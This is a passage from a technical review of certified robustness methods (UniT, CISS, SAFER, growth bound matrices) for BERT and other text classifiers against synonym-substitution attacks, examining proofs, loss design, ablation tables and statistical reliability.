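R̂ ≤ R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_y) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

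the theorem promises the class y for every text in A(X). The proof is short. Every allowed text lies within R̂ of x and therefore within R, where the Gaussian guarantee applies.

As printed, the conclusion of UniT's theorem is that h(x′) = y for every allowed text x′. But h is the base model, and Cohen and colleagues proved their guarantee only for the smoothed model, so the base model could still misclassify x′. Zhao and colleagues correctly state the corresponding theorem for CISS in terms of the smoothed model, and UniT's theorem needs the same wording.

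The slip doesn't invalidate the certified scores, because UniT's algorithm tests the vote. The algorithm follows the same procedure as CISS, with the exact R̂ in place of the interval bound. Anyone who uses the model also needs to take a vote to get the guarantee, because a single ordinary run of BERT has none.

Predicting by vote takes fewer copies than certifying, but the procedure abstains when the votes for the top two classes are too close. In an ImageNet experiment by Cohen and colleagues, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. They also warn that an attacker who cannot change the winning class may still be able to narrow its lead and force an abstention.

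One advantage of Gaussian noise is that R doesn't depend on the word list. If someone adds synonyms to the list, they can keep the stored R for each text and recompute only R̂, without running BERT again. SAFER draws its noise from the word lists, so it usually has to sample again when they change. The model with Gaussian noise might still lose many certificates, because it wasn't trained to bring the new synonyms close together.

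### What long texts demand of the word vectors

Suppose a text has 100 words and each can move by 0.5. Then R̂ = √(100 × 0.5²) = 5. Because R cannot exceed 3.17σ with 9,000 samples, σ must be at least about 1.6. For 400 such words, R̂ is 10 and σ must be at least about 3.2. Both minimums assume a unanimous vote, so σ must be larger if some noisy copies get the wrong class.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, measured BERT's word vectors before fine-tuning and found average lengths from 0.95 for the most common words to 1.45 for the rarest group. The average distance from a word to its three nearest neighbours ranged from 0.77 to 1.30. A movement of 0.5 is therefore small for a synonym swap. If each of the 100 words could move by 1.2, R̂ would be 12 and σ would have to be at least 3.8.

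Noise with σ = 1.6 adds a vector of length 1.6 × √768 ≈ 44 to each word, at least 30 times the average length of the word's own vector. A trained model can still classify the text because the noise is spread over 768 directions, with a standard deviation of only 1.6 along each, and the model can ignore the directions that don't help to separate the classes.

The harder requirement is that texts with different labels must be far apart. If two texts have certificates for different classes, the balls around them cannot overlap, because the smoothed model would then have to assign two classes to the same point. Two 100-word reviews with R̂ = 5 must therefore be at least 10 apart. If they differ in only four words, and those words contribute equally to the distance, each word must be at least 5 from its counterpart, because √(4 × 5²) = 10. That is ten times as far as replacing a word with a synonym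 can move it. For two 400-word reviews that differ in four words, the factor is twenty.

BERT's original vectors fall far short of this requirement. Their average lengths are at most 1.45, so two vectors of typical length can't be more than about 2.9 apart. Multiplying all the vectors by a constant wouldn't help, because it would also move synonyms apart. Training has to change the relative distances by drawing synonyms together and pushing apart the words that decide the label.

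UniT encourages this with the same hinge term as CISS. Because R̂ now comes directly from the word vectors, training can reduce it only by moving words closer to their substitutes. The task is easier when opposing texts differ in many words, or when many words have no substitutes and so add nothing to R̂. If only 25 of the 100 words can change, R̂ falls from 5 to 2.5.

### Substitutes that split into several pieces

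The formula for R̂ assumes that each word has one vector. BERT's tokenizer keeps common words whole but splits many rare ones into pieces, each with its own vector. One swap in Ye and colleagues' paper replaces "movie" with "cinematographic". If the tokenizer splits the longer word, the altered text has more vectors than the original. The two texts' vectors then can't be subtracted from each other, so the theorem doesn't apply.

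This problem can be handled in several ways, but each changes what the certificate covers. Removing substitutes that split would shorten the word lists. Averaging the pieces into a single vector would keep the lists intact, but the certificate would apply only if the deployed model also averaged them. Padding every word to a fixed number of pieces would preserve the tokenizer's output but change BERT's input and the distances. The *UniT* paper doesn't specify a rule, so it is unclear whether its Type II certificates cover such substitutes.

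Type I doesn't have this problem. *SAFER* needs only the model's outputs, and Ye and colleagues note that it works for models that use whole words or pieces of words.

### Results against CISS

Ye and colleagues compared three combinations of structure and loss. The DR loss is the cross-entropy plus penalties for the feature extractor and the classifier head. The natural accuracies in the table are certified robust accuracy (CRA) divided by the certification ratio.

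| Data | Structure and loss | Natural accuracy | Certification ratio | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | CISS, cross-entropy | 93.9% | 94.37% | 88.60% |
| Yelp | CISS, DR loss | 93.8% | 95.15% | 89.22% |
| Yelp | UniT, DR loss | 93.9% | 97.21% | 91.24% |
| AG News | CISS, cross-entropy | 87.3% | 94.48% | 82.47% |
| AG News | CISS, DR loss | 87.4% | 94.86% | 82.93% |
| AG News | UniT, DR loss | 85.4% | 98.71% | 84.32% |

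With the same loss, moving from CISS's structure to UniT's raises CRA by 2.02 points on Yelp and 1.39 on AG News. This change accounts for about three-quarters of the total improvement over the original CISS. The table has no Type II result for UniT with plain cross-entropy, so it doesn't show how much the DR loss adds within the new structure.

The gain comes entirely from the certification ratio. Natural accuracy hardly changes on Yelp and falls by two points on AG News, where UniT does better only because it certifies nearly all of its correct predictions. This fits Ye and colleagues' explanation that a tighter R̂ makes certificates easier to obtain. But UniT also removes CISS's encoder and decoder, so BERT receives a noisy vector for each word instead of the decoder's output. The comparison cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

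The size of the gain is also uncertain. On Yelp, UniT scores 2.64 points higher than the rerun of the original CISS, but only 0.66 points higher than the 90.58% that Zhao and colleagues published.

Both papers certify the whole test set at 99.9% confidence, with the same version of BERT and the same final weight and margin in the hinge term. The rerun used fewer noisy copies, and *UniT* does not give σ, but CISS's score barely depends on either. The difference between the rerun and published CISS scores could still come from the word list or from training. If the word lists differ, UniT's score isn't comparable with the published CISS score and the rerun is the fairer baseline, but if they are the same, the rerun probably understates CISS.

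### The three estimates again

Ye and colleagues also repeated their test of a smaller and a larger estimate of R̂ in the hinge term, this time with UniT on Yelp.

| Estimate in the loss | UniT: natural accuracy | UniT: certification ratio | UniT: CRA | CISS: CRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 96.72% | 1.08% | 1.05% | 0.78% |
| Original R̂ | 93.86% | 97.21% | 91.24% | 88.60% |
| Upper | 90.37% | 99.15% | 89.60% | 89.18% |

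The upper estimate raised CRA by 0.58 points in CISS but lowered it by 1.64 in UniT. Ye and colleagues conclude that UniT balances accuracy and certification better because it avoids intervals.

But the two experiments may not be equivalent. For CISS, Ye and colleagues based the estimates on the coordinates that move least and most. In UniT, the coordinates belong to individual words, and those of a word without substitutes never move. If they calculated the estimates the same way for UniT, the lower estimate is zero for any text containing such a word, which would explain why the model certifies almost nothing.

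The upper estimate has the opposite problem. It is calculated as if all 768 coordinates of every word moved as far as the coordinate that moves most, even for words that cannot change. It could therefore exceed the true R̂ by a much larger factor in UniT than in CISS, and this alone might explain why it reduced UniT's score. The results support using the exact R̂ in UniT, but they are weak evidence that intervals limited CISS.

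### The cost of Type II training

Type I training takes three passes through the data, usually about 10 minutes on an Nvidia A6000. Type II takes 110 passes on Yelp and 200 on AG News, or about 48 hours on an A100 for both datasets. On Yelp, this means processing 49 million training examples instead of 1.3 million. The difference may arise partly because Type II has to rearrange BERT's word vectors, while Type I can leave them roughly where they are.

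Certification is expensive too. Running BERT on 9,000 noisy copies of each of the 126,670 Yelp test reviews takes about 1.1 billion runs.

Ye and colleagues had trouble training CISS on smaller datasets, so they limited the Type II comparison to Yelp and AG News. They left out IMDB and SST2, a two-class set of film-review texts with 67,349 training examples. But Zhao and colleagues had trained CISS successfully on IMDB, so the failure may come from the settings or the implementation rather than the method itself.

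The paper also does not give Type II scores for UniT on SST2 or IMDB. The omission matters most for IMDB, which has the longest texts of the four datasets and so should be the hardest test for noise added to the word vectors.

### How much UniT unifies

Both types of training now start from the word vectors and use the same three modules and the DR loss, so a better feature extractor or a new penalty can be added to either type without redesigning the model.

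UniT provides a shared training framework, but the two certificates remain separate. Type I still requires a vote gap above 2q_X, while Type II requires R̂ ≤ R, and only Type II needs the hinge term during training. The proof for Type I is SAFER's. In their conference slides, Ye and colleagues credit the Type I guarantee to SAFER and present a new theorem only for Type II.

Methods can also share a loss without UniT's shared architecture, though that architecture makes it simpler. The DR loss raised CISS's CRA by 0.62 points on Yelp and 0.46 on AG News while CISS kept its own encoder and decoder.

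Ye and colleagues don't compare the two types, although a common framework should make it easier to find out which works better. UniT's Type I scores are 97.87% on Yelp and 94.31% on AG News, which are 6.6 and 10 points above its Type II scores. Part of the difference comes from the test conditions, since Type I uses a sample of texts and 99% confidence. The word lists may also differ.

Natural accuracy is easier to compare because it doesn't depend on the certification rule. In a separate attack test on 1,000 texts, BERT trained with the DR loss, apparently using Type I training, had a natural accuracy of 98.4% on Yelp and 92.9% on AG News. The Type II models had 93.9% and 85.4%. Gaussian noise at the word vectors therefore seems to reduce accuracy considerably more than random synonyms do, and training with it takes far longer.

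A direct test would certify both types on the same texts, with the same word lists and confidence level. UniT's architecture would even let researchers apply both rules to one set of trained weights. But they could not simply add the two sets of certificates, because a vote over random synonyms and a vote over Gaussian noise are different smoothed models, and a certificate for one doesn't guarantee the other's prediction.

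## Separate penalties for the feature extractor and the classifier head

UniT's decoupled regularisation (DR) loss adds two terms to the cross-entropy. One limits how far substitutions move the feature extractor's output, and the other rewards a wide prediction margin at the classifier head.

### What cross-entropy leaves open

Let z be the feature extractor's vector for the original text, z′ its vector for a copy with replaced words, and M(z) the prediction margin that the head computes from z. The head is a single layer, so with two classes

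M(z′) = M(z) + a · (z′ − z),

where a is the head's weight vector for the true class minus its weight vector for the other class. A substitution can therefore lower the margin by at most ‖a‖ × ‖z′ − z‖.

Word-space training computes the cross-entropy from the altered copy alone. With two classes it equals log(1 + e^(−M(z′))), which depends only on the left side of the equation. Suppose two models both give the altered copy a margin of 3. The first gives the original text a margin of 3.1, so the substitution removed 0.1, and the second gives it a margin of 5, so the substitution removed 2. The loss is 0.049 in both cases, although the second model is far more sensitive to the substitution. The loss could fall because the original margin widens, because the vector moves less, or because the head gives less weight to the direction in which it moves, and cross-entropy does not distinguish among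 these changes.

The gradient also shrinks as the model becomes confident. At a margin of 3, the true class has a probability of 95.3%, and the gradient is 4.7% of its maximum. This matters because training covers only a few of the allowed copies of each text. UniT's word-space training takes only three passes through the data, apparently with one random copy of each text per pass, while certification draws 5,000 new copies. A model can classify the three training copies confidently and still spread the others so widely that some cross the decision boundary.

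In their conference slides, Ye and colleagues also criticise cross-entropy for not accounting for the certification target. The DR loss doesn't contain SAFER's threshold of 2q_X either, so it addresses this criticism only indirectly, by pushing the votes towards unanimity.

### The terms of the loss

The feature extractor's penalty is the distance between the two vectors:

ℓ_fr = ‖z′ − z‖.

Ye and colleagues chose Euclidean distance over cosine similarity because it is directly linked to the margin through the bound ‖a‖ × ‖z′ − z‖.

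The head's term starts from the original text's vector and adds a little Gaussian noise:

ℓ_cr = −max(M(z + ε), 0), where ε ~ N(0, ν²I).

This noise is unrelated to the noise in a Gaussian certificate, and the model uses it only in training. While the margin is positive, widening it lowers the loss. If the margin is negative, the term is zero and has no gradient, so the cross-entropy term must correct the mistake.

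The two terms form one penalty with a floor ξ, and the penalty joins the cross-entropy with a weight β:

ℓ_mr = max(ℓ_fr + αℓ_cr, ξ)

ℓ_dr = ℓ_ce + βℓ_mr.

The settings are ν = 0.1, α = 0.7, ξ = 0.6 and β = 1. Training with Gaussian noise at the word vectors also keeps the hinge term on the two radii. Since the loss needs vectors for both the original and the altered text, it takes about twice as much computation as cross-entropy alone.

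### When the penalty stops acting

The floor and the inner maximum switch off parts of the penalty. The table shows four invented cases. Three of them use a distance of 1.75, which is close to the average Ye and colleagues measured on IMDB after training with cross-entropy.

| ‖z′ − z‖ | M(z + ε) | ℓ_fr + αℓ_cr | ℓ_mr | What has a gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | −0.5 | 1.75 | 1.75 | the distance only |
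| 1.75 | 1.0 | 1.75 − 0.70 = 1.05 | 1.05 | the distance and the margin |
| 1.75 | 2.0 | 1.75 − 1.40 = 0.35 | 0.60 | nothing |
| 0.50 | −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | nothing |

In the last case, the model misclassifies the text, and only the cross-entropy can correct the error because the copy is too close to the original for the penalty to have any effect.

Geometrically, the penalty draws a ball around z with radius

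r = ξ + α max(M(z + ε), 0)

and pulls z′ inwards if it lies outside. A text with a margin of 1 has a ball of radius 1.3, and a text with a margin of 2 has one of radius 2.0. Texts far from the decision boundary may therefore move further than texts close to it. For a copy at a distance of 1.75, the pull stops once the margin exceeds about 1.64, which corresponds to a confidence of 84%.

The ball does not guarantee correct classification. With two classes, the boundary lies M(z)/‖a‖ from z. If the margin is 2, the ball of radius 2.0 stays on the correct side only when ‖a‖ is at most 1, which the penalty does not enforce. A copy could therefore cross the boundary without leaving the ball, and the cross-entropy would penalise it only if training drew that copy.

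### Results with random word replacements

Ye and colleagues compared the DR loss with plain cross-entropy, which SAFER uses, and with projected gradient descent (PGD) and TRADES, two established losses that treat the model as a whole. PGD alters the input step by step in the direction that raises the loss and trains on the result. TRADES trains on the original input and penalises the difference between the predictions for the original and altered inputs. The table gives certified robust accuracy (CRA) for BERT with SAFER's certificate.

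| Loss | IMDB | SST2 | Yelp | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 85.36% | 91.65% | 97.19% | 93.78% |
| PGD | 87.52% | 90.28% | 97.86% | 93.98% |
| TRADES | 86.80% | 90.44% | 97.56% | 93.96% |
| DR | 89.04% | 93.02% | 97.87% | 94.31% |

The DR loss comes first on all four datasets. It beats cross-entropy by between 0.53 points (AG News) and 3.68 points (IMDB), and the next-best loss by 1.52 points on IMDB, 1.37 on SST2, 0.33 on AG News and 0.01 on Yelp.

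How much of this could be chance depends on the number of test texts. The CRA figures for IMDB in *UniT*, including those in the ablations, are all multiples of 0.08% except one, 88.34%, which may be a misprint for 88.32%. This pattern points to a sample of 1,250 reviews, the number that Ye and colleagues used in *SAFER*. If so, the model trained with the DR loss was certified on 1,113 reviews and the one trained with cross-entropy on 1,067.

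A score of 89% on 1,250 reviews has a standard error of about 0.9 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.3 points if the samples are independent, and probably less if both models are tested on the same reviews. The lead over cross-entropy on IMDB is 2.8 of these standard errors, so the choice of test reviews is unlikely to explain it. The lead over PGD is only 1.2 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

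The SST2 scores correspond to whole numbers of texts out of the 1,821 in the test set, if the paper truncated the scores instead of rounding them. With that many texts, the DR loss's 1.37-point lead over cross-entropy is about 1.6 standard errors.

These calculations account only for uncertainty from the choice of test texts. Training BERT again with a different random seed also changes the result, and *UniT* reports one score per setting. The baseline is also uncertain, since the DR loss leads by 1.7 points instead of 3.7 when compared with the 87.35% that *SAFER* reports for IMDB. The original version of SAFER trained only BERT's top layer, while Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained model in their version for *UniT*.

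In its comparison with PGD and TRADES, *UniT* also doesn't report how it adapted either loss to text, how large the alterations were or how carefully it tuned each method. Both scored more than a point below plain cross-entropy on SST2, possibly because of poor settings. In the *CTBENCH* results on images, equal tuning removed much of some methods' apparent lead, which is a reason for caution here.

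### Accuracy under attack

Ye and colleagues also ran TextBugger, an attack that misspells words as well as replacing them with similar ones, on 1,000 random texts from each dataset. The table gives accuracy under attack, with natural accuracy in brackets.

| Data | PGD | TRADES | DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 62.0% (87.1%) | 57.8% (84.8%) | 72.7% (86.9%) |
| SST2 | 87.6% (91.5%) | 86.3% (91.7%) | 89.8% (93.3%) |
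| Yelp | 92.4% (96.9%) | 91.9% (97.0%) | 96.9% (98.4%) |
| AG News | 85.5% (93.7%) | 84.4% (94.3%) | 87.6% (92.9%) |

The differences here are clearer than in the certified scores. On IMDB, the DR loss leads PGD by 10.7 points, about five standard errors, with almost the same natural accuracy. On Yelp it leads by 4.5 points, but 1.5 of those points match its lead in natural accuracy. The leads on SST2 and AG News are around two points and could be due to chance. The table has no column for cross-entropy, so it doesn't show how much the two penalties add to ordinary training on replaced words.

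The IMDB model's certified accuracy is 89.04%, but its accuracy under attack is only 72.7%, so the two tests must differ. TextBugger's misspellings are outside the substitution sets, and Ye and colleagues appear to have attacked the base model, which the certificate doesn't cover.

### Taking the loss apart

The main ablation trained BERT on IMDB with different parts of the loss. One row uses joint logit pairing, which penalises the distance between the class scores for the original and altered text, ‖g(z′) − g(z)‖, where g is the classifier head. This penalty applies to the feature extractor and the head together. The third column converts CRA into a number of reviews, assuming a sample of 1,250.

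| Added to cross-entropy | CRA | Certified reviews | Natural accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.36% | 1,067 | 86.03% |
| Joint logit pairing | 86.64% | 1,083 | 86.36% |
| Distance term only | 88.08% | 1,101 | 87.62% |
| Margin term only | 85.92% | 1,074 | 87.42% |
| Both, margin at z without noise | 87.68% | 1,096 | 87.45% |
| Both, margin at z′ | 85.76% | 1,072 | 85.71% |
| Both, margin at z + ε (the DR loss) | 89.04% | 1,113 | 87.87% |

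The distance term provides most of the gain, 34 of the 46 additional certificates. The margin term adds seven on its own and twelve when combined with the distance term. Twelve reviews out of 1,250 is about one percentage point, which is weak evidence for the margin term, although Ye and colleagues call both terms indispensable.

The distance term also beats logit pairing by 18 reviews. This is a little surprising, because logit pairing penalises exactly the movements that change the class scores. With two classes, the scores depend on at most two of the 768 directions in which the vector can move. The distance term penalises movement in all 768, including directions that currently have no effect on the scores. This may help because the head's weights change during training, so those directions may affect the scores later.

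#### Certified accuracy above natural accuracy

In five of the seven rows, CRA is higher than natural accuracy, which is impossible if both were measured with the same model on the same texts. For the full DR loss, the gap is 1.17 points and would imply a certification ratio of 101.3%.

None of the natural accuracies is a multiple of 0.08%, so they probably come from a different set of reviews, perhaps all 25,000. The 1,250 reviews may happen to be easier than average. The gap of 1.17 points is only 1.3 standard errors, so chance could plausibly explain it. Alternatively, the natural accuracies may describe the base model and the certificates the smoothed model, which might be slightly more accurate. Neither explanation invalidates the certificates, but in both cases the two columns don't give a certification ratio.

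If the natural accuracies cover all 25,000 reviews, their standard error is about 0.2 points, so they are more reliable than the certified scores. Natural accuracy rises by 1.84 points from plain cross-entropy to the DR loss, half as much as CRA does. Some of the gain in CRA may therefore come from better classification rather than greater stability. A plausible reason for the better classification is that cross-entropy uses only the altered copies, with their odd synonyms, while the margin term also rewards the correct label on the original text. With the margin term alone, natural accuracy rises by 1.39 points and CRA by 0.56.

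#### Variations in the design

Ye and colleagues also kept the distance term and replaced the margin term with alternatives. In the table, t stands for M(z + ε).

| Second term | Distance | CRA |
|---|---|---|
| logit pairing | plain | 85.44% |
| max(−t, 0) | plain | 86.24% |
| −t | plain | 86.64% |
| −max(t, 0) | squared | 87.36% |
| −max(t, 0), as in the DR loss | plain | 89.04% |

The first three combinations all score below the 88.08% of the distance term alone, so adding a badly chosen second term can lower the score. Ye and colleagues attribute the first result to overlap between the terms, since logit pairing also depends on ‖z′ − z‖ and gives it too much weight. The unrestricted margin −t still has a gradient on misclassified texts, for which the model has not yet learned useful vectors.

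The score for max(−t, 0) is harder to explain. This term is zero whenever the margin is positive, so if both runs used the same floor, the loss on correctly classified training texts is the same as with the distance term alone. The two versions differ only on misclassified texts, which are common early in training and should become rare later, yet their scores are 1.84 points apart. Either the early misclassified texts have a lasting effect, or the gap is due to chance.

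The noise in the margin term raises a similar doubt. With two classes,

M(z + ε) = M(z) + a · ε,

and the last part averages zero. Unless the text is close to a point where the penalty switches on or off, the noise therefore leaves the average gradient unchanged. If ‖a‖ is 1, it typically shifts the margin by only 0.1. But *UniT* reports a gain of 1.36 points from adding it. The scores also don't change smoothly with the noise level. They are 87.68% without noise, 87.44% at ν = 0.05, 89.04% at 0.1, 88.08% at 0.15 and 86.96% at 0.2. On this evidence, the peak at 0.1 may well be luck.

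#### The choice of settings

Ye and colleagues varied each of the four settings on IMDB while holding the others fixed.

| Setting | Values tried | CRA |
|---|---|---|
| Noise ν | 0.05, **0.1**, 0.15, 0.2 | 87.44, **89.04**, 88.08, 86.96 |
| Margin weight α | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, **0.7**, 0.9 | 88.08, 88.72, 88.24, **89.04**, 89.04 |
| Penalty weight β | 0.5, **1**, 1.5, 2 | 88.40, **89.04**, 88.24, 83.60 |
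| Floor ξ | 0, 0.2, 0.4, **0.6**, 0.8, 1 | 86.40, 86.96, 87.92, **89.04**, 88.34, 87.44 |

The chosen value, in bold, always has the highest score or ties for it. *UniT* mentions no separate validation set. If Ye and colleagues chose the settings using the same reviews they report scores on, 89.04% is the best of 16 somewhat random scores and probably overstates what the loss would achieve on new reviews.

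The other 15 scores are a fairer basis for comparison. Their median is 88.08%, and 14 of them are above cross-entropy's 85.36%, so the improvement over cross-entropy doesn't depend on a lucky setting. Only nine are above PGD's 87.52%. An estimated advantage of about 2.5 points over cross-entropy therefore seems reasonable for IMDB, but it's still unclear whether there is an advantage over a well-tuned PGD loss. Several runs per loss on the full test set could settle this, since Ye and colleagues have published their code and one training run takes about 10 minutes.

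The most harmful weight setting is β = 2, which lowers CRA by 4.6 points compared with β = 1.5 and leaves it below the score of plain cross-entropy.

### Why the modules resist separate treatment

The distance term doesn't involve the head, so its gradient reaches only the feature extractor and the word embeddings. The margin term depends on z as well as on the head's weights, through M(z + ε), although Ye and colleagues describe it as confined to the classifier. Unless the code blocks the gradient at z, the margin term also trains the feature extractor to move the original text away from the boundary. This changes the vector that the distance term measures from.

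A more basic problem is that one module can offset a change in another. If training halves every vector that the feature extractor produces and doubles the head's weights, all class scores, votes and certificates stay the same. But in the second row of the table of invented cases, the distance falls from 1.75 to 0.875 while the margin stays at 1.0. The sum therefore falls from 1.05 to 0.175, which is below the floor, so the penalty has no further effect even though the model is as fragile as before.

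The margin term has the same weakness. Doubling the head's weights and constants doubles every margin without changing which class wins on any copy. SAFER's certificate is computed only from the winning classes, so larger margins do not improve it. The loss has no term that fixes the scale of either module.

Ye and colleagues' measurements on the IMDB test reviews leave room for some offsetting.

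| Measure | Cross-entropy | DR loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of ‖z′ − z‖ | 1.752 | 0.382 |
| Variance of ‖z′ − z‖ | 1.374 | 0.494 |
| Mean of M(z′) − M(z) | −0.060 | −0.032 |
| Variance of M(z′) − M(z) | 0.877 | 0.282 |

The average distance falls by 78%. The mean change in the margin is not very informative, because copies that raise the margin cancel those that lower it. The root-mean-square, which combines the mean and variance, measures typical size without this cancellation. It falls from 2.11 to 0.80 (62%) for the distance and from 0.94 to 0.53 (43%) for the change in the margin. The model trained with the DR loss is therefore more stable, but each unit of movement changes its margin about 1.5 times as much as it does without that loss. Partial rescaling would produce this result, but it could also arise without rescaling if the penalty mostly removed movement in directions that do not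 affect the head's output.

Comparing ‖z′ − z‖ with the distance between reviews of opposite classes would tell the two apart, since rescaling changes both distances by the same factor. *UniT* doesn't report the distance between classes. A figure in the paper shows 5,000 altered copies of one review, whose average distance is 1.768 with cross-entropy and 0.353 with the DR loss, but it also lacks the distance between classes for comparison.

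The average distance of 0.382 is also below the floor of 0.6, where the penalty has no gradient even for a text with no margin. The penalty must therefore have its main effect early in training, when margins are small and the ball is tight. Nothing pushes the copies apart again when the ball grows. Dropout may also contribute. It randomly switches off some of BERT's activations during training, so z and z′ would differ more in training than in testing.

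The terms can also work against each other. When Ye and colleagues computed the margin from the altered text's vector z′ instead of z + ε, CRA fell to 85.76%, 2.3 points below the distance term alone. The penalty then becomes ‖z′ − z‖ − αM(z′) while it is active and the margin is positive, so z′ appears in both parts. Moving z′ a distance s from z in the direction of a adds s through the first part and subtracts αs‖a‖ through the second. With α = 0.7, the penalty therefore falls as z′ moves away whenever ‖a‖ is greater than 1.43. Minimising it would then move the copies apart, although it is meant to keep them close. The altered term also duplicates an effect of cross-entropy, which already widens the margin at z′.

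### The module without a penalty

The DR loss has no separate term for the embedding module. Gradients from the other terms reach the word vectors, but no term directly measures the distance between a word and the synonym that replaces it. This omission matters mainly for word-space training, because with Gaussian noise the hinge term on R̂ already acts as a penalty on the word vectors.

*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on where a penalty works best, though it reports no certificates and does not test UniT. The researchers trained BERT to detect rumours and repeated each experiment 20 times. One method pulls the vectors of synonyms together and pushes those of other words away. Another aligns the model's outputs on original and attacked texts, a whole-model penalty like logit pairing. The table gives the share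 of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better.

| Training | Synonym attack | Rephrasing attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 58.3% | 43.6% |
| SAFER | 47.2% | 45.4% |
| Penalty on word vectors | 43.8% | 47.3% |
| Penalty on outputs | 42.0% | 37.6% |

Both penalties protected against synonym attacks better than SAFER's random replacements did. The penalty on word vectors gave no protection against rephrasing, where a language model rewrites parts of the text, while the penalty on outputs helped against both attacks. The comparison somewhat favours the output penalty, because only that method used attacked texts in training. The standard deviations over the 20 repeats were between 2.5 and 4.4 points. These are larger than most of the differences in UniT's ablations, but attack success on a small dataset probably varies more than certified accuracy.

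Chai and colleagues also warn that a penalty's strength is hard to choose, because a strong penalty can reduce accuracy on unaltered texts and a weak one has little effect. A third penalty for the embedding module would add another weight to tune and be subject to the same offsetting between layers.

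## Penalties built from provable bounds

UniT's distance term depends on one randomly altered copy of each text at a time, so a low penalty doesn't rule out a harmful copy that was never sampled. Other methods penalise an upper bound on how much any allowed substitution can change the model's response. The bound may be loose, but it covers every allowed substitution, so it can in principle also provide certificates after training. Interval training already applies this idea to the network's final scores, and the methods below apply it to particular modules.

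### How the modules' bounds combine

Suppose that substitutions can move a text's word vectors by a distance of at most 0.5. The feature extractor stretches any distance by a factor of at most 4, and the classifier head turns a movement of length 1 into a change of at most 2 in the prediction margin. The margin can then change by at most

0.5 × 4 × 2 = 4,

so every text with a margin above 4 gets a certificate. The factors 4 and 2 are Lipschitz constants. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch a distance.

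Halving any of the three numbers halves the bound, so a penalty on any module can help. Penalising the product also avoids the rescaling problem in UniT's loss, because halving the extractor's outputs and doubling the head's weights leaves the product at 4. Rescaling can still lower a penalty on only one factor without changing the product.

Multiplication also compounds any looseness. If all three numbers are 1.5 times too large, the bound is 3.4 times too large. With twelve layers, the same error in each would make the bound about 130 times too large.

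The product of the modules' constants can be a loose bound even when each constant is exact. Suppose the extractor maps a word vector (x₁, x₂) to h₁ = 4x₁ and h₂ = x₂, and the head computes a margin of 2h₂. The constants are 4 and 2, so the bound on the change in margin is 8 for a movement of length 1. But the margin equals 2x₂, so it can change by at most 2. The bound is loose because the extractor stretches distances most in a direction that doesn't affect the margin, and a single constant per module contains no information about direction.

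### Growth bound matrices

Bouri and Saoud keep a separate limit for each pair of input and output. Their growth bound matrix (GBM) for a function F is any matrix G with

|∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ| ≤ Gᵢⱼ at every permitted input.

Each entry limits how fast output i can change as input j moves. For the two-module example, G = (0, 2), which correctly shows that x₁ has no effect. If a substitution shifts the input by δ, the mean value theorem gives

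|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ |δⱼ|.

An appendix to the paper also incorrectly states that the largest entry of G is a Lipschitz constant under the L∞ norm. For F = x₁ + x₂, both entries of G are 1, but F changes by 2 when both inputs increase by 1. The correct constant is the largest row sum of G. The error doesn't affect the inequality above, which adds up the entries.

The training loss mixes cross-entropy with the sum of all the entries:

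L = (1 − β) L_ce + β Σᵢⱼ Gᵢⱼ.

How G is computed depends on the network. In a CNN, a filter takes a weighted sum over a few neighbouring words and applies an activation function whose slope is at most 1. Max-pooling then keeps the filter's highest value in the text. An entry of G is therefore the largest weight the filter can apply to that input. For one step of S4, a recurrent model whose state update is linear, the entries come directly from products of the weight matrices. For an LSTM, computing G requires interval bounds on the gates, the factors that control how much of the old state the network keeps.

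The penalty covers only the feature extractor, because Bouri and Saoud freeze the word vectors and F ends before the classifier head. With a ReLU CNN, training could therefore lower the penalty by the same rescaling, without changing any class score. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, discourages this only mildly. Training with the penalty reduced the sum of the entries from 10,475 to 4,010 for a CNN and from 96.5 to 45.3 for a BiLSTM, which reads the text in both directions. Some of that reduction may be due to rescaling.

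To certify a text, one would also have to include the head. With two classes and a head whose weight difference is a, the margin can fall by at most

Σᵢ |aᵢ| Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ |δⱼ|.

This bound is probably too loose to be useful for long texts. Max-pooling outputs the value from one window of three to five words, so changes elsewhere in the text cannot add to the changes in that window. But the sum over j adds the effects of all the words. If every word in a 200-word review can move equally far, the sum is at least 40 times larger than a bound that considers one five-word window at a time.

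For the BiLSTM, Bouri and Saoud compute G only for the last step in each direction. Because the steps share weights, the penalty may make the whole network more stable, but a certificate would also require propagating the bound through every earlier step.

### Adding a limit on curvature

In Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, the penalty also covers curvature, which is how quickly the slopes themselves change. The Smooth Growth Bound Tensor T limits the second derivatives:

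|∂²Fᵢ/∂xⱼ∂xₖ| ≤ Tᵢⱼₖ at every permitted input.

The bound on the output gains a quadratic term,

|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ |δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ |δⱼ| |δₖ|,

and the loss becomes L_ce + β Σ Gᵢⱼ + γ Σ Tᵢⱼₖ.

For a CNN with the smooth activation function tanh, the tensor has a closed form. An entry is the filter's largest weight on input j, times its largest weight on input k, times 4/(3√3) ≈ 0.77, the greatest curvature of tanh. Since those largest weights are the entries of G,

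Tᵢⱼₖ = 0.77 Gᵢⱼ Gᵢₖ.

The curvature penalty is 0.77 Σᵢ sᵢ², where sᵢ is the sum of row i of G. In a CNN, it uses only information already in G, but it penalises filters with large weights more heavily.

For example, let a feature be tanh(z), where z has weights of 0.5 and −0.3 on two inputs that a substitution can move by up to 0.4 and 0.2. The linear term is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.26, and the quadratic term is ½ × 0.77 × 0.26² ≈ 0.026, so the bound is 0.286.

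But the linear term alone guarantees that the feature changes by at most 0.26, because G limits the slope everywhere. Adding the quadratic term can only loosen the bound, although Bouri and colleagues present the method as giving tighter certificates.

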